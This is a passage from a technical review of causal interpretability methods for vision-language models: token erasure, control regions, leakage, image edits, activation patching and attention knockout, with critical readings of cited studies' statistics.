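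Other evidence suggests that zeros aren't especially harmful. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), which contrasts LLaVA-1.5's computation with and without visual information, tested several ways of removing that information on MMHalBench, a benchmark for hallucinated answers. Zeros and a vector trained to represent the absence of visual input worked about equally well, with scores of about 3.5. Shuffling the visual tokens (3.22) and replacing them with noise (3.15) were less effective. But the test removed the whole image, so it provides little evidence about how a patch of zeros in an otherwise intact image affects the rest. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their own analysis with zeros, they reproduced only some of their results, so the choice of replacement can affect a study's conclusions.

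### Erasing something else for comparison

In 2023, before most of this work on hidden states, Reich and colleagues built a comparison between relevant and irrelevant objects into a metric called Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG). It applies the ideas of sufficiency and comprehensiveness to the answers themselves instead of their probabilities, for models that receive an image as a list of detected objects. If $\hat a$ is the model's answer with all objects, only the relevant ones or only the irrelevant ones, then question $j$ counts as well grounded when

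$$\hat a_{j,\text{all}} = \hat a_{j,\text{rel}} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat a_{j,\text{all}} \neq \hat a_{j,\text{irrel}}.$$

The metric doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. A model that wrongly calls the cart "silver" passes if it still answers "silver" when only the cart is in the list and changes its answer when the cart is left out.

Reich and colleagues took the relevant objects from GQA's annotations. A detected object counted as relevant if its box had an IoU above 0.5 with an annotated one, and as irrelevant if it covered no more than 25% of any relevant object. Both reduced lists excluded detections that met neither condition. Across the models they tested, 22.6% to 36.2% of questions were well grounded. The most accurate model, OSCAR+, answered 70.5% of GQA questions correctly, but only 26.4% of its answers were well grounded. The best-grounded model, VLR, which follows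 explicit symbolic steps, answered 57.3% correctly.

The run with irrelevant objects is essential. Without it, an answer counts as grounded if it stays the same with only the relevant objects, so a model that ignores the image would get a perfect score because its answer never changes. When Reich and colleagues dropped this run on a version of GQA with different training and test sets, between 62% and 82% of questions passed, compared with 15% to 38% under the full metric.

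FPVG has weaknesses that also affect later methods. The annotations may mark one soccer player as relevant when the picture shows a whole team in the same jersey, so the "irrelevant" objects still reveal the color. The run without the relevant objects also removes other objects. With the main detector, an image had 91 detected objects on average, of which 5 were relevant and 62 irrelevant. That run kept only the irrelevant objects and so removed 29, and a changed answer could partly reflect the loss of the 24 that were in neither group. A control run that removed 29 irrelevant objects instead would have shown how often answers change just because that many objects are missing.

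Studies that erase an object's visual tokens in current VLMs often erase the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens as a control. Liu and colleagues did this when they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for an object's bounding box. The model succeeded 84.5% of the time with all tokens intact, 19.6% with the object's tokens erased, and 84.4% with the same number of random tokens erased. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* added a control for tokens with unusually large vectors, which may store information about the whole image. Erasing the object's tokens still reduced performance more than erasing the same number at random.

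Random tokens are a weak control because they are scattered. Each one usually has intact neighbors with similar content, while erasing an object removes a whole connected region. When Lan and colleagues dropped most of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens at random, performance fell only slightly, which shows how little scattered losses can matter. A better control is a connected block the same size as the object, ideally one that covers another object, since a patch of sky contains less information.

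Another option is to subtract the control's effect. Son, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?*, call the control a placebo edit. They represent each object in an aerial photograph by its own token and ask the model, for example, whether there is a ship in part of a harbor. Their score is the fall in the probability of "yes" after deleting the ship's token, minus the fall after deleting tokens irrelevant to the question. If the falls are 0.20 and 0.05, the score is 0.15.

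### The evidence margin

*Evidence-RL* goes a step further and compares the fall for the relevant region with the spread of falls for other regions. The evidence region $\Omega^{\text{ev}}$ is an object's bounding box. For comparison, the method picks three random boxes of the same area, each with an IoU of at most 0.05 with the evidence region. For any region $\Omega$, it replaces the visual tokens with their neighbors' mean and measures $s(\Omega)$, the fall in the log-probability of the answer that the model itself produced. The evidence margin is then

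$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{s(\Omega^{\text{ev}}) - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the falls for the three comparison regions, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The function $\tanh$ squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. A margin near zero means that erasing the object hurt the answer about as much as erasing something else.

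Suppose erasing the cart lowers the log-probability by 0.35, and erasing the comparison regions lowers it by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The comparison falls have a mean of 0.2 and a sample standard deviation of 0.1. The cart's fall is therefore 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the margin is $\tanh(1.5) \approx 0.91$. (Dividing by 3 instead of 2 when calculating the variance would give 0.95.)

The margin saturates quickly. If erasing the cart lowered the log-probability by 0.5 instead of 0.35, leaving 61% of the original probability, the margin would be 0.995. If it lowered the log-probability by 2, leaving 14%, the margin would be 1.000 to three decimal places. Saturation suits the paper's purpose of rewarding a model during training without letting extreme values dominate, but it makes the margin a poor measure of how strongly an answer depends on an object.

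A small fall can still give a high margin. If the comparison falls are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, a fall of 0.03 for the cart gives a margin of 0.99, although erasing the cart made the answer only 3% less likely. Three regions are also too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. If the falls for the evidence region and the comparison regions all came from the same normal distribution, the margin would still reach 0.91 about 16% of the time. For a single question, the raw falls are more informative than the margin.

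The comparison works better when averaged over many questions. The mean margin was 0.268 with the intended object boxes and 0.015 with boxes around random objects. In a test on 500 counting questions, erasing the evidence region lowered the log-probability by 2.57 on average, compared with 0.64 for the comparison regions. Without a control, the researchers would have attributed the whole 2.57 to the object, although erasing an arbitrary region of the same size lowers the log-probability by a quarter as much. The evidence region had the larger effect on only 63% of the questions, so a minority with very large falls must account for much of the difference in averages. This share dropped to 40% when the researchers replaced the images with blank ones, as it should if the effect comes from image content. Some of the misses probably occur because the boxes mark objects in general and may not contain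 what the question asks about.

Gupta and colleagues didn't include a comparison region. Their contrasts between operations, and between right and wrong answers, cancel out damage that is the same on both sides, but the individual grounding strengths still include it. This matters most for small values, such as the average for filter questions.

### Traces that the encoder leaves in other tokens

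A good replacement value and a matched comparison region correct for erasing too much information, but not too little. The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so the tokens for the horse or the street may hold some information about the cart's gold color, which remains after the cart's tokens are erased. Interpretability researchers call this leakage, and it makes the measured grounding strength too low.

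Lan and colleagues looked for signs of this mixing by dividing an encoder's patches into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks and comparing the patches' vectors at each layer. The blocks were most distinct around layers 7 to 9. Their vectors then grew more alike, until the blocks were hard to tell apart by layer 23. Mixing would have this effect, but so would a component that the encoder adds to every patch's vector, and that component need not carry information about any particular object.

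The amount of leakage probably differs between models. Gupta and colleagues found that an object's tokens are about four times as separable from the rest of the image in Qwen2.5-VL as in LLaVA-1.5-7B (scores of 0.106 and 0.025). They suggest that erasing the same object therefore removes less specific information in LLaVA. If so, a lower grounding strength in LLaVA could come from its encoder, even if its language model relies on the object just as heavily.

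Erasing a margin around the object should remove some of the traces. When Liu and colleagues extended the erased area by one token on every side, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success at stating the bounding box fell from 19.6% to 2.6%. Leakage into neighboring tokens could explain the drop, but so could the outline of the erased area. Because the area is filled with identical vectors, a model could sometimes use its outline to place the box, and widening the area would then make the box too large. The outline would help little with a question about color, so widening the erased area is a cleaner test of leakage there.

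Leakage also can't explain every weak effect. Son and colleagues gave the language model only one token per object and no patches of the original image, so no patches could reveal a deleted object, although the tokens for nearby objects may have carried some of its surroundings. In crowded scenes, deleting the object in question lowered the probability of "yes" by only 0.002 more than the placebo edit did, unless they had trained the connecting network on examples of edits. In sparse scenes, the difference was 0.148 without that training. A model can evidently learn to answer questions from object tokens and still respond very little when one of them is removed.

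### Removing the object from the image

Editing the image before it enters the encoder avoids leakage, because no token can contain information from pixels the encoder never received. It also works with models whose hidden states are inaccessible. Lan and colleagues applied this approach to seven open models, including one with 32 billion parameters. They used GPT-5 to extract the object's name from the question, Grounding DINO to draw a box around the object, and SAM2 to trace its outline. They kept only cases with a single, clearly identifiable target.

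They then blacked out either the outlined object or its whole box, and used an image-editing model, Gemini-3, to replace the object with an unrelated one. For the POPE benchmark they started with 149 questions whose correct answer was "yes", of which 117 had a usable replacement image after manual checks. The table shows how often each model said that the object was present:

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
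|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.46 | not reported |

Lan and colleagues interpret the high rates after blacking out the object as a sign that the scene alone can lead a model to answer "yes". But a black silhouette still shows the object's shape, and a model that recognizes a giraffe from its silhouette is using visual evidence of the giraffe. This objection is weaker for a question about color, since the silhouette doesn't show whether the cart was golden.

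Covering the whole box removes the shape, and lowered the rates by a further 0.10 to 0.31. Some of that decline supports the objection, but it's hard to say how much because the box also hides the object's immediate surroundings. Qwen3-VL-32B still said "yes" 74% of the time, which the silhouette can't explain. But the black rectangle keeps the object's rough size, position and proportions, and it shows that something is hidden. A person who saw a black square at the end of a player's arm might reasonably guess "yes" when asked whether the picture contains a baseball glove. Lan and colleagues report no run with an equally large black box elsewhere in the image, so the effect of the box itself is unknown.

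The images with replaced objects best address the objection. Replacing an object leaves no silhouette or obvious gap, and the correct answer is "no", but the models still answered "yes" to between 27% and 63% of the questions. With 117 images, each rate has a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points, so the differences among the Qwen models may be due to chance, but none of the rates is close to zero. Some errors could come from imperfect edits, such as a leftover shadow or a replacement that resembles the original, although the manual checks should have caught the worst cases.

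A general habit of answering "yes" is unlikely to explain why models still say "yes" after an edit. When Lan and colleagues used an entirely black image and also allowed the answer "unknown", LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and all three Qwen models never said "yes" to questions about objects that had been present. The "yes" answers after an edit must therefore depend on something in the rest of the picture, though how much it contributes varies with the benchmark. On MME, blacking out the box reduced Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of "yes" answers from 0.83 to 0.28, a much larger drop than on POPE.

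The edits also weakened the preference for "yes". On the POPE questions, the average gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" was 4.56 for the original images, 2.20 with the object blacked out, 1.14 with the box blacked out, and 1.05 with the object replaced. "Yes" was typically about 96 times as likely as "no" for the original images, about 9 times as likely with the object blacked out, and about 3 times as likely under the other two edits.

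Blacking out an object in the image also affects patches outside it, because the encoder spreads the influence of the black pixels just as it would have spread the object's. Inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible background, reduces this problem but can introduce false details. Any edit also changes the input to every layer, so it can show that a model used the object, but not which tokens carried the information or in which layers the model used it.

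## Restoring and swapping representations to find where the evidence lies

Researchers use *activation patching* to find which tokens carry the evidence for an answer, and in which layers. They run a model on two versions of an image and copy selected hidden states from one run into the other. If the images differ only in the color of a cart, and copying the hidden states of the cart's tokens changes the answer, then those tokens held information about the color that the model used. The method comes from research on text-only language models. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to BLIP, an early VLM.

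### Three runs and a recovery fraction

In the *clean run*, the model receives the original image, and the software saves its hidden states. In the *corrupted run*, the model receives a damaged version, for instance with blur or random noise. The *patched run* repeats the corrupted run, but at one layer the software overwrites the chosen hidden states with the ones from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual. If $s$ is a score for the answer, such as its probability, the recovery fraction is

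$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the score is 0.30 in the clean run, 0.20 in the corrupted run and 0.25 in the patched run, then $R = 0.05/0.10 = 0.5$, so restoring the states recovered half of the score lost to corruption. An $R$ of 0 means that restoring them had no effect on the score, and 1 means that it brought the score all the way back to its clean value. $R$ can fall outside this range, because a patch can raise the score above the clean one or lower it below the corrupted one.

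The fraction $R$ is unreliable when the corruption barely lowers the score. If noise lowers it only from 0.30 to 0.29, a random shift of 0.01 changes $R$ by 1.

Restoration tests whether tokens are sufficient, while erasure tests whether they are necessary, so restoration can detect evidence that the model also has elsewhere. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested both sufficiency and necessity on seven open models, using all of an image's tokens, in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. They restored clean image tokens in runs with blurred, noisy or dark photographs, and inserted the degraded tokens into clean runs.

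Around layer 9 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, restoring the image tokens still repaired most of the answers that the damage had changed, but degrading them no longer broke most of those answers. By then, the text tokens after the image already held enough information. The two tests gave these different results over about 1.3 layers in LLaVA and 4.4 in Gemma 4 12B. Erasing the image tokens within those layers would suggest that they no longer mattered, although they could still determine the answer.

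Restoration has the opposite weakness, because restoring a token may recover nothing even when the model uses that token. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an AND gate, which is active only if both of its inputs are. To answer "Is the boy holding the stick?", a model may need both objects. Restoring only the boy or only the stick in a noisy image would then recover nothing, while erasing either one would hurt the answer.

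Patching in the cart's hidden state from layer 16 of the clean run also brings in anything that earlier layers moved into it from other positions. Patching therefore shows where the information is at a given layer, which may not be where it entered the model.

### Swapping in a different object

The second image can also be an undamaged one that shows the same scene with a silver cart. The software then copies the silver cart's tokens into the run with the golden one. This has an advantage over erasure, because general disruption could make "golden" less likely but would rarely make the model output "silver". The experiment can locate whichever property differs between the two images, so a silver cart reveals where the model stores the color, and a golden horse in the cart's place would reveal where it stores the kind of object.

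*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the type of corruption and the choice of score can change which parts of a language model appear to matter. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that the type of corruption had a large effect in a VLM. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name an object and copied the hidden states of the question's tokens from a run with one image into a run with another. When the second image showed a different object, the copied states almost never changed the answer. When the second image was pure noise, the copied states produced the right answer for all synthetic images and 82% of natural ones. Patching into a run with a noise image shows what a model can use when it has no better evidence, which may differ from what it normally uses.

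Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, swapped the visual tokens for one region between realistic images. Each of their 60 image pairs comes with a question, such as "Can I cross the light now?", and the two images differ by a local edit, here to the traffic light, that changes whether the combination of image and question is safe. They tested three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only the 15 to 25 pairs that each model judged correctly. In the early layers, replacing the edited region's tokens with those from the other image moved the verdict a substantial part of the way toward the other image's verdict, but usually not all the way. The effect faded in later layers.

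Some of the missing effect probably comes from information that the vision encoder spread to tokens outside the region. But in 46 of the 60 pairs, the image editor also altered pixels outside the intended region, and those changes could have influenced the verdict too. An estimate from the other 14 pairs would avoid this problem, but it would be based on very few examples.

### Tracing an object through the layers

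Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, used restoration to trace an object from the image to the answer. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and asked whether each contained an object that was in fact present. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole image lowered the probability of "yes", and they measured how much of the lost probability each patch recovered.

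Each patch restored one kind of state at one layer for one group of tokens. The state was the output of attention, the output of the feedforward network, or the whole hidden state. The tokens were divided into seven groups: the visual tokens before, on and after the object, the early part of the question, the object's name, the late part of the question, and the last token. With three kinds of state, seven groups and 32 layers, there were 672 combinations per question.

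Restoring the hidden states of visual tokens mattered mainly in layers 0 to 10, and restoring the last token's hidden state mattered mainly in layers 18 to 31. In the layers between, the output of attention at the last token had a strong effect, which suggests that the last token collects information from the rest of the sequence there. The last token's attention to the object's visual tokens and to its name rose sharply around layer 15.

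Two features of the design limit these results. The last token's final hidden state determines the answer, so restoring that state always recovers the full effect, however the model processed the object. The correct answer was always "yes", so a patch that only made the model more likely to say "yes" would count as recovering the object. Questions about absent objects would distinguish this bias from actual recovery of the object.

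Li and colleagues then used their findings to reduce errors. They took the last token's attention and feedforward outputs from the layers with the highest recovery and added them to later layers. On POPE's hardest questions, which ask about objects that are absent from the picture but often appear alongside those in it, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 78.96% to 85.17%. Accuracy was 78.46% when they applied the method to only the first ten layers and 80.42% with only the last ten, which is evidence that the middle layers are important.

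The exact recovery values seem to matter less, since accuracy was still 84.42% without them as weights. The method also helped a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, much less, raising its POPE score from 88.49% to 89.04%.

### Whether influential tokens lie on the object

*Where To Look?* patches much smaller units, restoring a single visual token at a single layer of the vision encoder. It checks whether the tokens with the highest recovery overlap the object's bounding box. The first test used CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, and measured recovery with that score instead of an answer's probability. Across 100 samples, the correlation between a token's recovery and its IoU with the box was 0.062. The correlation rose slightly in the later layers but stayed weak.

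The larger models gave similar results with two types of corruption, blur and the kind of noise used to train image generators called diffusion models:

| Model | Correlation with diffusion noise | Correlation with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 |
| InternVL | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| SmolVLM | 0.001 | −0.002 |

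SmolVLM's values come from a single run, while the other models' are averaged over 6 to 10 runs. SmolVLM's values also include a negative Jaccard index, which is impossible because the index is a ratio of counts.

*Where To Look?* concludes that highly influential tokens often lie outside the object. Its main example is a token that recovered 0.718 of CLIP's score and had an IoU of only 0.049 with the object's box. But a low IoU doesn't mean that the patch lies outside the box. If the box has the area of $A$ patches and a fraction $o$ of the patch lies inside it, then

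$$\text{IoU} = \frac{o}{A + 1 - o}.$$

With $o = 1$ this is $1/A$, so no patch in a 20-patch box can score above 0.05. The example token's score of 0.049 would put it wholly inside a box of 20.4 patches, or about half inside a box of 10. The box can't be larger than 20.4 patches, because then even a patch wholly inside it would score below 0.049. Common versions of CLIP cut an image into 49, 196 or 256 patches, so a box of 20.4 patches would cover between 8% and 42% of the image, a plausible size for a person in a photograph. The influential token could well have been on the object. Several other highly ranked tokens did not overlap the box, so those do support the paper's conclusion.

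Combining images with different box sizes weakens the correlation between recovery and IoU. Low IoU values don't weaken it within a single image, since correlation ignores scale. Suppose two images have 100 patches each, one with a 4-patch object and the other with a 50-patch object, and every patch has a recovery of 1 inside the box and 0 outside it. The correlation is 1 within each image but 0.47 when the tokens from both are combined, because the IoU is 0.25 for patches on the small object and only 0.02 for those on the large one. The paper doesn't state whether it combined tokens in this way.

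The correlation is also low if only a few of the object's tokens matter. Suppose an image has 196 patches, the object covers 20 of them, and two of the object's tokens have a large effect while all other tokens have none. The correlation is then only 0.30, although all of the evidence is inside the box. Random variation in the other tokens' recovery would lower it further. The reported values are still small by this standard, but they are weaker evidence of poor grounding than they would be if a well-grounded model could be expected to score close to 1.

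Another figure in the paper suggests a stronger link with the object in some models. It apparently counts how many of the most influential tokens also rank among those with the most box overlap. For LLaVA-1.5 with diffusion noise, the two lists shared 2.0 tokens on average, and the paper's Jaccard index implies that each list had about 10. Two random lists of 10 from LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches would share 0.17 on average. For InternVL, the lists shared 0.08 tokens, no more than expected by chance. The models may therefore differ more than the correlations suggest.

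### Evidence spread over many tokens

Patching one token at a time misses evidence that works only in combination. Bhutani and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly with the clean image but wrongly with a degraded one, and measured how many tokens they had to restore to recover the correct answer. They estimated each token's effect by multiplying the change in its hidden state by the gradient of the clean answer's log-probability, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that state. They then restored the tokens from largest estimated effect to smallest.

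In LLaVA-1.5-7B's vision encoder, restoring about 15 of the 576 tokens in ranked order repaired half as many answers as restoring all of them. In random order, it took about 127 tokens. The three other models with a vision encoder needed between 12 and 23 ranked tokens. The evidence is therefore concentrated in a small part of the image, though usually in more than one token. The ranking doesn't use bounding boxes, so these numbers don't show whether the tokens lie on the object.

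Some single tokens do have large effects. In *Where To Look?*, the highest recovery from any one token averaged between 0.32 and 0.95 with diffusion noise, excluding SmolVLM. Taking the maximum over so many tokens biases these values upward, as it does for grounding strength, and a small gap between the clean and corrupted scores can inflate them further. Other researchers intervene on many tokens at once. For example, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) changes every position when it steers a model between the image content and the model's learned expectations.

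Testing the object's tokens as a group gives a different result from testing them singly. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* compared erasing them with erasing an equal number of tokens that a gradient-based method had rated most important. Erasing the object's tokens did more harm in all three models, in both classifying and locating the object. The paper concludes that the essential information for both tasks lies within the object's boundaries. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that influential tokens are mostly outside the object, but it leaves open whether other kinds of question depend on tokens there.

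### Position information outside the box

Questions about left and right seem to depend on such tokens. In Cui and colleagues' experiment with three colored squares, swapping the left and right squares' tokens reliably changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answer only when the swap included the background strips. The strip swap worked on the visual tokens entering the language model and in layers up to about 24. It reversed only the order of the squares, so general damage is unlikely to explain the changed answers.

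However, including the strips makes the swap much larger. The image has 12 by 12 tokens, each square covers 2 by 2, and each strip is 4 tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the image, swapping only the squares replaces 8 of the 144 tokens, and including the strips replaces 96. The comparison therefore shows that some of the order information the model uses lies outside the squares' own tokens, but not how far from the squares it lies.

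Cui and colleagues also trained a probe on only the squares' tokens to distinguish left, middle and right, then applied it to the strips. At layer 10 of Qwen2-VL-7B's vision encoder, the probe gave the correct position an average probability of 0.74 for background tokens in the same columns as a square, but only 0.25 for tokens elsewhere in the image.

In Gemma-3-4B, the corresponding values were already 0.90 and 0.20 before the first attention layer. The patches haven't exchanged any information by then, so a background token can't contain anything about the square. The probe must be reading the background token's own position, which Gemma's encoder adds to every patch at the start. Some of what the strips appear to encode about an object is therefore just each patch's position.

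The encoder also represents the order of the objects. In another test, Cui and colleagues shifted the squares so that the same spot held the rightmost square in one image and the leftmost in another. A probe trained on both layouts could still tell the leftmost square from the rightmost. When they swapped strips between such images, the model gave substantial probability to both the answer that fits the absolute position and the one that fits the order.

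How much the encoder contributes varies by model. In Pixtral-12B, the strip swap had no effect when applied to the visual tokens entering the language model and worked only in layers 8 to 17. The language model apparently computed the order itself, but not reliably, since Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is less direct. Cui and colleagues strengthened the position signal in all visual tokens of COCO images and report that this corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on spatial questions, compared with 13.1% for random changes. But they picked the best strength for each question after seeing the outcomes. When they chose the strength using separate questions, the method corrected 18 of 52 errors, compared with 9 for random changes. The position signal therefore seems to matter in real photographs too, but these results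 don't show that the background carries it, because the method changes every token.

Measures confined to a bounding box, such as grounding strength, may not be comparable across types of question. Color seems to be available from the object's own tokens. When Cui and colleagues removed the order from the visual tokens and took the background from an empty image, Qwen2-VL-7B still named the right color 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. It can't have read those colors from the empty background. Position questions also draw on the background, so a model could get a lower grounding strength on them than on color questions even if it used the image just as much.

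Researchers could check for this by repeating the erasure on a wider area that includes the rows and columns around the object, and erasing equally large bands elsewhere as a control. If the wider erasure increased the effect much more for position questions than for color questions, the box alone probably left out evidence that the model used.

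## Blocking the routes from the object to the answer

Erasing or swapping the cart's tokens shows what they contribute, but not how their information reaches the answer. To study that, researchers leave the tokens intact and disable either the attention step or the feedforward network (MLP) in a layer. Blocking attention cuts a route because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, only attention moves information between positions. Disabling the MLP leaves the routes open but stops a position from processing what has arrived there, for instance from turning visual information into something closer to the word "golden".

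Gupta and colleagues disabled each kind of step in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one layer at a time, on the same GQA questions they used to measure grounding strength.

### Disabling attention

*Attention knockout* prevents one position from reading another. The software adds $-\infty$ to the score between the two positions before the layer converts scores into weights. The blocked source then gets a weight of zero, and the other weights grow until they sum to one again. Let $\alpha_{\text{ans},j}$ be the weight that the answer position gives to position $j$ in one attention head, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of object tokens. The new weights are

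$$\tilde\alpha_{\text{ans},j} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \in \mathcal{B} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha_{\text{ans},j}}{1 - \sum_{k \in \mathcal{B}} \alpha_{\text{ans},k}} & j \notin \mathcal{B}. \end{cases}$$

If 0.2 of a head's attention falls on the cart, the denominator is 0.8, so every remaining weight is multiplied by 1.25. A weight of 0.4 on the word "cart" becomes 0.5.

Let $w$ be the share of attention on the object, $o$ the weighted average of the object's value vectors, and $r$ the weighted average of all the others. The head's output changes from $wo + (1-w)r$ to $r$, a difference of

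$$r - \big(wo + (1-w)r\big) = w(r - o).$$

The knockout therefore has little effect if the head gives the object little weight, or if the rest of the sequence supplies nearly the same values. For example, the question's tokens or neighboring patches could already carry the cart's color.

Gupta and colleagues block only the answer position's attention to the object, in all heads of a single layer. The question's tokens can still attend to the object at that layer, and the answer position can still attend to it at the other 35 layers. They chose this design because blocking every route at once would not show which layer matters.

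### Disabling the feedforward network

To disable the feedforward step, Gupta and colleagues set its output to zero at a chosen set of positions $\mathcal{S}$. The hidden states at those positions then leave layer $\ell$ exactly as the attention step left them:

$$H_i^{(\ell)} = \hat{H}_i^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for every } i \in \mathcal{S}.$$

In one version, $\mathcal{S}$ contains the object tokens. The cart's tokens then miss one layer of processing, but they keep their earlier information, which remains available to other positions. This is much milder than erasing the tokens. In the other version, $\mathcal{S}$ contains only the answer position, which loses one step in converting the information it has gathered into an answer.

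### Effects on correct answers

The table shows the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer for questions the model answered correctly. Each value is based on the layer where the intervention had its largest effect.

| Operation | Object tokens erased | Answer position's attention to the object blocked | Answer position's MLP zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| select | 0.975 | 0.074 | 1.104 |
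| relate | 0.894 | 0.164 | 1.438 |
| verify | 1.134 | 0.050 | 0.956 |
| query | 0.918 | 0.224 | 1.965 |
| exist | 1.147 | 0.043 | 0.822 |
| choose | 0.310 | 0.190 | 1.744 |
| filter | 0.214 | 0.139 | 1.438 |

For select, blocking direct attention would lower a probability of 0.60 only to 0.56, while erasing the object would lower it to 0.23. The direct effects are larger for relate and query, but still less than a quarter of the effect of erasure.

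Erasing the cart at layer 4 changes what every position reads from it in all later layers, while a knockout at layer 4 stops one position from reading it at that layer only. The effect in one column is therefore not a share of the effect in the other. Suppose the answer position reads the cart in ten layers, and each reading adds 0.3 logits to the lead of "golden" over "silver". The direct route then contributes 3 logits, but blocking it one layer at a time never removes more than 0.3.

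### Blocking many layers at once

One remedy is to block several consecutive layers. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, does this because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual connections, which carry each position's state from one layer to the next.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 images with questions such as "What is on the bed?" It blocked the last position from reading the object's tokens and a one-token border around them, in about ten layers at a time. The model lost none of its correct answers when the block covered layers 1 to 10, 18% when it covered layers 15 to 24, and 11% when it covered layers 21 to 31. The direct route from the object to the last position therefore matters mainly in the middle and late layers.

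The paper also blocked all layers, and it had erased the same groups of tokens in a separate experiment. Together, the results show how much of the object's influence depends on the direct route:

| Tokens affected | Correct answers lost when the tokens were erased | Correct answers lost when the last position couldn't read them at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 33% | 18% |
| Object and one-token border | 87% | 33% |
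| Object and two-token border | 92% | 32% |

Erasing the object's tokens along with the one-token border broke most of the answers, but two thirds survived when the last position could never attend to those same tokens. General damage from the erasure probably doesn't explain the difference, since erasing 40 random tokens broke no answers. Most of the surviving answers must have depended on information that reached the last position through other tokens.

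Later visual tokens could relay information about the object to the answer, because the causal mask lets them attend to earlier ones. Previous research had suggested that models might summarize the image in its last row of tokens. But in the paper, blocking that row from attending to the rest of the image lost no answers, so the question's tokens are a more likely relay.

### The route through the question

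Zhang and colleagues found that in LLaVA models, the question's tokens gather general information about the whole image in the lower layers, then information about the relevant objects in the middle layers. The last position reads the combined result in the higher layers. If the word "cart" already carries the cart's color by then, blocking the last position from attending directly to the cart in the image removes only a second copy of that information.

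Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, tested how much a model can do with this route alone. They asked InternVL2-76B, an open model much larger than most in this field, to describe 80 COCO photographs. In one condition, the request's tokens could read the image but the generated words couldn't. In another, this was reversed. They scored the descriptions with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and incorrect content.

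The descriptions scored 0.4 when the generated words had no direct access to the image. The visual content in those descriptions must have come through the request's tokens, even though a request to describe an image doesn't name any object. The score was 0 when the request's tokens had no access to the image. Direct access might still be useful to the generated words, because the model chooses its first word at the end of the request, and a bad first word could make the rest of the description wrong.

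Access to the image in layers 20 to 40 was enough for scores of 0.75 to 0.81, so most of the transfer can happen in the middle of the network. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the important layers were roughly 4 to 20. Without direct access to the image, InternVL2-76B could still name the main content of a scene but lost fine details. Kaduri and colleagues therefore suggest that the question's tokens hold a general summary of the image, while the details in the generated words come directly from the image.

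The length of the answer also affects how much the direct route matters. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B counting questions about synthetic scenes and real photographs. When the model answered immediately, blocking the answer's access to the image did not measurably lower accuracy. Blocking the question's access to the image lowered accuracy unless the block started above about layer 44 for the synthetic scenes or layer 24 for the photographs. By those layers, the question's tokens apparently held the information needed to answer.

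When the model reasoned step by step before answering, blocking the answer's access did lower accuracy. On the synthetic scenes, starting the block after 32 generated tokens reduced the loss by about a third, and starting it after 64 left only a small loss. Supplying the objects' colors as text removed the loss, but adding text of similar length without the colors didn't. The model seems to rely on the image until the text contains the relevant facts. GQA answers are only a word or two long, so Osaka and colleagues would predict a small direct effect for them.

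The tokens that relay visual information to an answer can even belong to a different question. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) put several questions about one scene into a single prompt and found that the tokens of earlier questions passed on visual context, which helped the model find the objects that later questions referred to.

### Routes that the model uses but doesn't need

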